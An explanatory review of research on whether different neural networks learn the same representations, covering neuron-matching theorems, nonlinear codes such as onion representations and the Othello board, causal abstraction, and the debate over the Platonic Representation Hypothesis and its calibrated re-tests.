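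Minimality rules out some obvious counterexamples. Network A might do a computation early and then pass the result unchanged through a few spare layers, while network B has its spare layers first. Their outputs would agree even though their middle layers differed. But a ReLU layer can pass a signal on unchanged only by using neurons that are always on or pairs of opposite neurons, since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), and a minimal layer has neither.

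A harder problem is that a shared crease may not be enough to show that two preactivations are multiples of each other. In the first theorem, both preactivations were linear functions of the same preactivations, but here they can be complicated functions of the input. Suppose one neuron's preactivation is x. Another's is x when x is at least −1 and 2x + 1 when x is lower. Both are negative whenever x is negative, so ReLU gives them identical activations on every input, but neither preactivation is a multiple of the other.

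The theorem therefore holds only for generic parameters. Under further technical conditions, Yamins and Nayebi prove that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being exceptions. They give an example of an exception that took ChatGPT-5.5-Pro several hours to find. It consists of pairs of small softplus networks that compute the same function, although one has a middle neuron with no counterpart in the other. Networks of this size have 15 adjustable parameters, but only 12 can vary freely in the exceptional pairs.

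### Allowing for error

Since trained networks never match exactly, Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions of both theorems that allow for error. For two adjacent layers, the guaranteed share falls below m/d by an amount that grows with the square of the combined misfit of the two linear maps. They prove that this amount is finite but don't give its size.

For zippering, they score each pair of neurons from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and choose a required accuracy θ. Let e be the size of the misfit at the last layer, and suppose that going back one layer multiplies the error by at most L. For ReLU neurons whose preactivations have been scaled to a mean square of 1, the share of neurons in a layer of width d that match with accuracy θ, k layers back, is at least

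1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d).

If the required accuracy is 0.9, every neuron that falls short adds more than (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the squared error. Suppose that the layers have 1,000 neurons, the final error is 1, and L is 2. One layer back, the error is at most 2, so the squared error is at most 4. At most 400 neurons can then fall short, so at least 60% match. Two layers back, the squared error could be as high as 16, which would allow 1,600 neurons to fall short. The layer has only 1,000, so the bound no longer guarantees that any of them match.

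The final error in this example is already very small. If the last layer also has 1,000 neurons scaled in the same way, an error of 1 is a thousandth of the total sum of squares, so R² is about 0.999 if the neurons are centred. The error would have to be 1/512, or about four billionths of the total sum of squares, to guarantee a 60% match ten layers back.

This bound is a worst case, and real networks may do much better. But it also requires the final error to be small enough for the factor L to apply, and L can be large. For instance, if a layer has two nearly identical neurons, weight can shift from one to the other with almost no effect on the next layer, so the error in this layer can be large even when the error in the next is small. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these constants for any standard design.

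### The saw-tooth in trained networks

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) measured how well linear maps fit before and after each nonlinear step. They trained copies of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, from different random starting weights. The networks used softplus followed by random noise, to imitate real neurons. The researchers recorded activations for 10,000 photographs, fitted linear maps between copies on 80% of them and computed R² on the rest.

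A linear map fitted well before the softplus in every layer, but only moderately well after it, especially in the middle layers. The fit recovered before the next softplus, so R² plotted through the network follows a sawtooth pattern.

The 45-degree example shows the same pattern, with an R² of 1 before ReLU and 0.67 after. Thobani and colleagues confirmed that the nonlinear function caused most of the drop. They built a map that reverses the first network's softplus, applies a fitted linear map and then applies softplus again. This map predicted activations much better than a linear map did, and almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of it also predicted one animal's brain activity from that of others better than a linear map did.

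Yamins and Nayebi take the saw-tooth as a sign that the nonlinear functions are being used. It is also evidence that the neurons in these networks don't match one to one. If every neuron had a partner with the same preactivation, the partners would also have the same activation, and a linear map would fit as well after softplus as before. Matching neurons individually gave the worst predictions of any method Thobani and colleagues tried on these networks. These results suggest that a good linear fit at every layer can leave many neurons unmatched. They don't contradict the theorems, because the fit before softplus was good but not exact.

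The match isn't negligible, however. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another, using only reordering and positive rescaling of neurons to translate between them. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10%. Unrestricted linear maps did significantly better, which suggests that some of what the networks share is spread differently across their neurons.

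### Are real networks minimal?

Nobody has measured how many neurons in a large network are used in Yamins and Nayebi's sense. They argue that the share may be fairly high, because a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the neurons in each layer. They also point out that larger language models continue to make better predictions when trained on more data, so the extra neurons must be useful. That is indirect evidence at best, because a neuron can improve predictions a little without being needed by every good solution. Yamins and Nayebi suggest testing this by narrowing or pruning layers and seeing when performance drops.

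Even if the neurons match, the number of copies of each may differ, so a high CKA doesn't follow.

Trained weights may also not be generic, because training doesn't draw weights at random and could favour the exceptional cases. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this but leave the question open.

The crease argument also requires the inputs to fill a continuous region around each neuron's boundary, because a crease can't be located from isolated points. Pixel brightness can vary almost continuously, but one sentence can't change gradually into another, so the exact theorems are an idealisation for language models.

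### Why transformers are different

Most language models are transformers. Each block in a transformer reads from a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum. A block has an attention part and an MLP, which contains a layer of neurons with a nonlinear activation function.

No part of a transformer applies a nonlinear function to the coordinates of the residual stream one at a time. Each block reads from the stream and writes to it through weight matrices. In an idealised transformer without normalisation, you can therefore apply any invertible linear map to the stream's coordinates and adjust those matrices so that every output stays the same. This means two transformers can do the same computation even if no coordinate of one stream matches any coordinate of the other. Real transformers normalise vectors before each part reads them, which limits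 the maps that the weights can compensate for but doesn't single out individual coordinates in the way ReLU does.

The neurons inside the MLP do have privileged axes, and the first theorem applies to them if they use ReLU or softplus. For GELU, which many transformers use, Yamins and Nayebi expect the same result for adjacent layers but think zippering would need a new proof.

Attention is an intermediate case. An attention head compares words by taking dot products of vectors called queries and keys. If we multiply the queries by an invertible matrix R and the keys by the inverse of R's transpose, every dot product stays the same. The coordinates inside a head are therefore arbitrary, but whole heads can still match if they attend to the same words and add the same result to the residual stream.

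Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of zippering for this design. They start with a linear map between the two networks' final streams, match the MLP neurons of the last block, and subtract those neurons' contribution. They then do the same for the attention heads, which leaves a linear map between the streams at the start of the block. They repeat these steps backwards through the earlier blocks. This matches the used neurons and heads individually, but the streams only up to a linear map.

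Normalisation can break a step of this argument. If a neuron's partner has the opposite sign, subtracting the two leaves a remainder that is linear in the normalised vector but not in the stream. Yamins and Nayebi give an example in which two blocks have identical outputs even though no linear map relates their inputs, and they prove that such cases are exceptional too.

The theory fits a 2025 study by Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, which Yamins and Nayebi discuss. Vision transformers matched well when the comparison allowed linear maps or rotations, but there was little sign that individual coordinates matched. Those coordinates belonged to the residual stream, where the theory doesn't predict a match. Comparing MLP neurons would be a better test, because the theory predicts that they match.

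Godfrey and colleagues found a similar contrast in image classifiers. They counted how many neurons responded to a recognisable concept, then rotated the axes and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU after each addition to its residual stream, rotation reduced the number of interpretable directions. In a ResNet-50 without that ReLU, and in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks it, rotated directions were as interpretable as the original neurons.

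## The view that nonlinear translation is enough

A looser view than the linear one counts two representations as the same if some invertible map, linear or not, turns one into the other, because both then contain the same information about the inputs. By this standard, the swirled photographs of cars and cats have the same representation as the originals.

### What a linear test can miss

Suppose two networks each have to remember two digits. One has a neuron for each digit and stores 3 and 7 as (3, 7). The other has a single neuron and stores them as 3.7. Both keep all the information, so anyone who knows the two schemes can translate between them without error.

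A linear map can do this in only one direction. It turns (3, 7) into 3.7 by adding a tenth of the second digit to the first. In the other direction, if all 100 pairs of digits are equally common, the best linear map explains 99% of the variance of the first digit but only 1% of the variance of the second, so R² for the pair is 0.5. To recover the second digit, you have to round 3.7 down to 3, subtract that from 3.7 and multiply the result by ten.

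The two pentagons are a more extreme case. A linear map between them explains nothing, but the quadratic map that doubles the angle turns the first into the second exactly. Another quadratic map turns the second back into the first by sending (c, s) to (c² − s², −2cs).

### Onion codes

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) describes trained networks that store symbols much as the number 3.7 stores two digits. These networks read one symbol at a time and keep a single vector, called the state, as their memory. They read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. The smallest networks repeated about 95% of sequences perfectly, and the larger ones repeated them all.

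The researchers used interchange interventions to find out how the state stores each symbol. These interventions replace part of a network's activations on one input, the base, with the same part of its activations on another, the source. Suppose the base is X d Y c and the source is b 4 a 1. If different directions in the state hold the symbols at different positions, copying the values along the directions for positions 1 and 3 from the source into the base should make the network output b d a c. The researchers trained a rotation to look for such directions, and they also looked for directions that hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the right output.

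| Neurons in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Directions for neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks mark a symbol's position by the size of its vector. Each symbol has one direction, wherever it comes in the sequence, and the network adds it to the state at a scale that shrinks from one position to the next. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol that dominates the state, removes it, and does the same with what is left. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. They tested the idea by adding to the state the difference between the vectors for a new symbol and an old one, scaled to suit the position. This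 replaced the symbol correctly 87% of the time in networks with 64 neurons. When they fixed the numbers that control how the scale depends on position, instead of learning them, accuracy fell to 21%.

Lack of space may explain the onion code. Thirty symbols in nine positions would need 270 separate directions, but a state of 64 neurons has only 64 dimensions.

On these small networks, a linear probe and an ordinary nonlinear probe both failed to read the sequence from the state. Only probes that removed one symbol before reading the next succeeded. Replacing a linear map with a generic nonlinear one is therefore not enough, because the map also has to suit the way the network encodes the sequence.

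A flexible method can also succeed on a network that uses a different code from the one the method assumes. The onion intervention worked on the largest networks too, even though they use separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the intervention's adjustable scales can imitate the way these networks fill one set of directions after another.

Nobody knows how common such codes are in larger models. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model computes with a nonlinearly encoded variable (*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, 2025).

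### The Othello board

A transformer that plays the board game Othello once looked like a good example of a nonlinear code. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained the model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones. It was never shown the board, but a nonlinear probe could recover the contents of each square from its activations, while linear probes did poorly.

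Those probes had to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes succeed if the classes are instead "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that their accuracy was 90.8% in the earliest layer and 99.5% in the last. The model also uses the directions these probes found, since adding them to its activations changed which moves it predicted as legal.

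The colours were so hard to read because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then mt is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. If all four combinations of m and t are equally common, mt is uncorrelated with both m and t, so a linear probe would learn nothing about a disc's colour, even from a network with one neuron for m and another for t.

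So linear probes can read Othello-GPT's board after all, but the example still shows how two linear codes could be related nonlinearly. Another network might store mt and t instead of m and t. One multiplication would translate either code into the other, while a linear map would carry over only t. If "the same representation" means encoding the same information about the board, the linear test would wrongly classify these two representations as different.

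Circular features, by contrast, are linear even though they take up more than one dimension. Both coordinates of a circle are weighted sums of the layer's activations, and a weighted sum with a threshold can pick out any single point on the circle. On the first pentagon, for example, the first coordinate is 1 for input 0 and at most 0.31 for the others. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained language models have multi-dimensional features that are linear in this sense. Translating between two networks' circles requires a nonlinear map only if the networks place the inputs around them in different orders, as the pentagons do.

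### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be certain that its concepts translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. For example, X₁ and X₂ might be the molecules in two distant parts of a container of gas, and Alice's latent might be the temperature. She wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

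Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent satisfies mediation, which means that it accounts for everything the two observables have in common. Once you know the temperature of a gas, for instance, you learn nothing more about the molecules in one part of it by observing those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observable alone determines it. Temperature satisfies redundancy too, because you can measure it in either part of the gas. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

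Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. With Bob's latent fixed, these answers are also independent, so they can always agree only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of his.

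Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. Alice's latent has to be a function of his in both cases, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine hers.

The guarantee covers only translation from Bob's latent to Alice's, because Bob's may contain details that Alice's lacks. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and Wentworth and Lorell call them isomorphic.

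Real latents meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of information. The mediation error measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent once Bob's latent is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one observable. The uncertainty that remains after seeing Bob's latent is then at most

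mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

In their example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000, with every possible bias equally likely at the start. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice's is whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is close to one half, and the redundancy error is about 0.058 bits. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with one bit if both outcomes were equally likely.

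This kind of approximation is very different from a high R². It limits how uncertain the translated value is, but not how complicated the translation is. The function could be a long lookup table, and the theorem doesn't constrain how a network arranges its latents in activation space. The bound also allows for errors only in mediation and redundancy, and still requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions.

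### Agents that succeed at the same bets

Success at the same tasks can also guarantee that an invertible map exists between two networks' representations. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies agents that observe only part of their environment and bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions. An agent's bets depend on its memory of its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Suppose the odds clearly favor one bet after one history and the opposite bet after another. An agent with the same memory after both histories will bet the same way and often lose, so agents that do almost as well as possible must have different memories after such histories.

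Nayebi then adds two assumptions. The memory must be minimal, meaning that it never separates histories that call for the same confident bets. The tests must be complete, meaning that whenever two histories differ in their confident bets, some test calls for opposite bets on them. As the agents' losses from bad bets approach zero, both memories sort the histories into the same groups, and an invertible map relates one agent's memory states to the other's.

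The map covers only the histories used in the evaluation and amounts to a relabelling. It need not be linear or even continuous, so two histories with nearly identical memories in one agent could have very different memories in the other. Minimality is also a strong assumption, because it excludes any agent that remembers something irrelevant to its bets.

### Any network can match any algorithm

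The main objection to this view is that unrestricted maps are too easy to find. On any finite set of inputs, some invertible map relates any two layers that give different inputs different activations, even if one of the networks has random weights. As in Newman's objection, knowing that some map exists therefore gives almost no information about whether the networks have learned the same representation.

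Requiring the translation to keep working when researchers intervene on the computation might fix this. Causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm, uses such interventions. Researchers replace one of the algorithm's intermediate values with its value on another input, make the corresponding change in the network (an interchange intervention), and check that the algorithm and the network give the same output.

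Suppose an algorithm receives four shapes, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs "true" if both checks give the same answer. The base input is circle, circle, square, square, so both answers are yes and the output is "true". The source input is circle, square, star, triangle, so both answers are no and the output is also "true". If the source's answer about the first two shapes replaces the base's, and the rest of the base stays the same, the answers become no and yes, so the output should be "false". A network can't pass this test by copying its output from either run. Its interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such tests that it passes.

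The network may not use separate neurons to represent the answer about the first two shapes. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible map from the layer's activations to new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and apply the inverse map to recover ordinary activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under mild conditions:

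- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's intermediate values.

The middle two conditions suggest why this is possible. Because every input has its own activation vector, the map can treat each input separately. Each output also has at least one vector that produces it, so the map can send every swapped combination to a vector that gives the answer the algorithm requires.

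Sutter and colleagues then trained alignment maps on real networks, using invertible neural networks as the maps. In one task, a small network with 16 neurons per layer compared four items. When they allowed only rotations and reflections, the accuracy for algorithms that compare pairs fell substantially in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Their most complex map also reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. But for an algorithm that starts by copying the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, and further experiments suggested that the maps weren't flexible enough.

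The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave the book to" with the name of the person receiving the object. The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. With nonlinear maps, it matched randomly initialised models of every size almost perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment map had near-perfect accuracy from the start.

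The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the results on random networks. Those results also count against using such maps to compare networks. If a trained model and a random one both match the same algorithm, matching it doesn't show that two networks have anything interesting in common.

### Restricting the map

Researchers can require an alignment map to work on new kinds of input. The maps for Pythia worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have stayed accurate on the new names. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about what a network computes are best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

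Another option is to allow only simple maps. Geiger and colleagues define implementing an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps, and note that a rotation was enough to find the pair-comparing algorithm in a trained network. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. This suggests that the maps captured something the model had learned.

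But a rule that allows only linear maps would miss the onion codes. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can miss information that a network uses, but with unrestricted maps one can find almost any algorithm, and there is no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can find features that a model doesn't use. They imagine a language model with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron that encodes the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so the model can't use it.

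Suppose this neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the value along the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The activations for "The man next to the counter" are then (−2, −1), and those for "The woman next to the counter" are (2, −1). An alignment map can rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one lies halfway between the gender and verb directions. Copying the woman's value on that axis into the man's activations moves them by (2, 2), to (0, 1). The model now predicts "are" instead of "is", as if it used gender to choose the verb. The researchers found such features in pretrained models on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

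### Comparing computations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare what two networks compute without first working out either algorithm. They define an interpretation as a description of a network's algorithm at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

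Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They change parts of network A that play no role in the task, which gives new versions with the same interpretation. They then check whether two versions of A have more similar representations than a version of A and a version of network B, and repeat this with A and B exchanged. Versions of the same network should almost always be more similar if A and B work differently, but only about half the time if they work in the same way. The score, called congruity, is 1 if this happens half the time and 0 if it always happens. It therefore measures how similar A and B are relative to the variation among versions of each network.

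Sun and Toneva first tried this on a case where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

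Next they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Congruity averaged at least 0.73 within each family and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and the Pythia models another. However, two Pythia models had higher congruity with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

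They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and identifying parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for tokens in general. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

This method still depends on which maps one allows. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that their definition can become trivial if any alignment between a network and an algorithm counts. They also measure the similarity of representations with linear fits in both directions, which can miss a shared method. For instance, two networks that add numbers by rotation, one on each pentagon, would have congruity close to zero.

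## The view that only neighbourhoods are shared

On the last of the five views, two representations are the same if each input has the same nearest neighbours in both. The distances to those neighbours can differ, and a linear map between the representations need not fit. Much of the interest in this view comes from a debate about whether networks trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, learn similar representations.

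### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on pictures or text are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. It compares the networks to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of objects outside, and treats pictures and text as different shadows of the same world. The paper gives three reasons to expect larger and more general networks to be more alike: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

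They first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations. They then ran the comparison of vision and language models mentioned earlier, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They found the ten pictures closest to each picture in the vision model, and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of the ten that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pictures. A picture whose lists have three items in common scores 0.3.

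Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten for lists drawn at random. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

They chose this measure after CKA showed only a "very weak trend". They considered CKA too strict for the purpose because it also depends on the similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

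### Comparing relations without a map

Nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't require a map between the two networks. The captions show which input in one network corresponds to which in the other, so researchers can compare the relations within each network directly. CKA doesn't require a map either, because it compares tables of dot products computed within each network. *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment* (2026) extends this idea and represents each input by its relations to all the others.

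Huh and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for convergence, and it too concerns a table of dot products. It applies to networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) their separate probabilities. For the best possible network of this kind,

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant.

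If dogs and leads turn up together eight times as often as they would by chance, the dot product of their vectors is log 8 plus the constant. Suppose that every event produces one picture and one sentence, both unique to it. Pictures of dogs and leads then turn up together exactly as often as sentences about them. A vision network and a language network would therefore learn the same table, up to a constant.

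This conclusion is much stronger than anything the overlap scores could show. The table determines the distances between inputs, and adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change those distances, so the two networks would agree on all of them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise arranges the possible criteria for agreement in a lattice, with the convergence that Huh and colleagues claim at the top and neighbour overlap near the bottom.

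Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. It is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, or to put the experience of a solar eclipse into words. They suggest two models might therefore agree only as far as their data contain the same information.

### Why larger networks look more alike

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common. Width is one cause. Suppose two layers each have d neurons, and their activations on n inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry in a layer's table of dot products between inputs is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. The other entries are sums of positive and negative numbers that partly cancel,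 so their typical size is only √d.

CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The n diagonal entries add about nd² to its numerator, and the other products nearly cancel because their signs are random. In the denominator each table's entries are squared, so nothing cancels, and the roughly n² other entries add about n²d. The result is

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers would have a CKA of about 0.16 if each had 192 neurons and about 0.89 if each had 8,192. The models in this debate cover about that range of widths. Real neurons are correlated with each other, which makes the effect smaller, but Gröger and colleagues found that the CKA expected by chance also rose with width in real vision models.

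Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because two random lists of k neighbours, chosen from n − 1 other inputs, have an average overlap of k/(n − 1), whatever the width.

Depth causes a different problem, which affects every measure. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model to compare with which layer of a vision model, so researchers often try every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. If the scores were independent random draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 2,304 about 3.5. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper networks still have more chances to get a high score by chance.

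### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring how similar two networks look when the captions are paired with the wrong pictures. The procedure, called permutation calibration, works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers with the correct captions, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer.
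3. Recompute the similarity of every pair of layers, and again keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold, τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
6. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0.

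Shuffling destroys the correspondence between pictures and captions but leaves the width of the layers, their number and the arrangement of points within each network unchanged. Any similarity that remains comes from chance.

For example, suppose a pair of small models has a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.16, while a pair of large models has a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. Both pairs have a calibrated score of about 0.17, even though the large models look much more alike by raw score.

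Picking the highest score again after each shuffle is important. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still favoured deeper networks.

### What was left of the trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models, drawn from five vision families and three language families. They used 1,024 captioned pictures, as Huh and colleagues had. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and how good the language model was.

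| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, which already corrects for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs of models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The measures that compare all the inputs at once lost most of their trend, while neighbour overlap kept almost all of its trend. Comparisons of video and language models showed the same pattern, although small video models had little overlap with any language model. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They consider this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same distances between all inputs would also have the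 same neighbours.

Calibration removed most of the evidence that global similarity grows, but by the global measures all 204 pairs of models were still significantly more alike than they were with shuffled captions.

The growth may be partly real. Shi and colleagues show that calibrating the highest score over many layers can itself remove a trend, and they consider global convergence an open question. The result for unbiased CKA suggests that the search over layers matters a lot, because unbiased CKA already corrects for the inflation due to width.

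CKA and Procrustes depend on distances among all the inputs, whereas neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close. The comparison therefore also leaves unclear whether the trend survived because overlap is local or because it ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by testing both relations and distances at local and global scales.

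### How local is the agreement?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 pictures is a fairly large neighbourhood. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that two models can agree on a picture's neighbours simply because the dataset has nothing closer. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make of car.

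Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original 1,024 pictures and adding more pictures to the set searched for neighbours. With 15 million pictures, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger datasets. When they compared the nearest 1% of pictures instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the dataset grew.

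Whether overlap rose with capability also depended on the size of the neighbourhood. With a million pictures, better language models had more overlap with the vision model on the nearest 1% of neighbours, but no longer on the ten nearest. So the models' representations seem to match more on broad categories than on fine detail, and the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis may be fairly coarse.

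Short captions may leave out too much detail, so Koepke and colleagues tested longer ones written with Google's Gemini model. Agreement improved up to about 100–250 words and then levelled off. Agreement between vision and language models was still only 51–58% of that between vision models when measured by RSA, which compares the order of all the distances, and 83–92% when measured by CKA, which gives more weight to the largest differences among inputs.

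The measurements by Koepke and colleagues also raise a problem for the claim that models agree on neighbours but not on distances. Gröger and colleagues based this claim on a version of CKA that weights each pair of inputs by exp(−distance²/2σ²). With σ at 0.1, most pairs of models were no more alike than chance. But Koepke and colleagues found that a picture's nearest neighbour among the 1,024 had an average cosine of about 0.80 with it. For vectors of length 1, that is a distance of 0.63 and a weight of about two billionths, so almost all the weight may have fallen on each picture paired with itself. With larger values of σ, Gröger and colleagues did find significant similarity, though it didn't keep growing as the models improved.

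Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, advised three of the four researchers who proposed the Platonic hypothesis. Phillip Isola, the senior author of that proposal, told Quanta Magazine in January 2026 that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals" and that he finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they differ. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements.

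### Do shared relations show a shared model of reality?

*Reality and Practice* accepts that networks are converging and that dot-product tables can measure this, but denies that either point supports the comparison with Plato. The mathematics only compares relations among inputs, and the table in the theoretical argument records how often things occur together in the data. The paper's relational reading draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. On this reading, categories are useful ways of grouping things, human practice connects pictures with words, and the networks are converging on a system of use that changes over time.

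The difference matters because the probabilities in the table could change while cakes stayed the same. People photograph birthday cakes with candles far more often than cakes in an oven, and that habit could change. Huh and colleagues could reply that people's habits are part of the world, since by "reality" they mean the probability distribution over events that produce the data. On that definition, the two sides disagree less about what networks learn than about what to call it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

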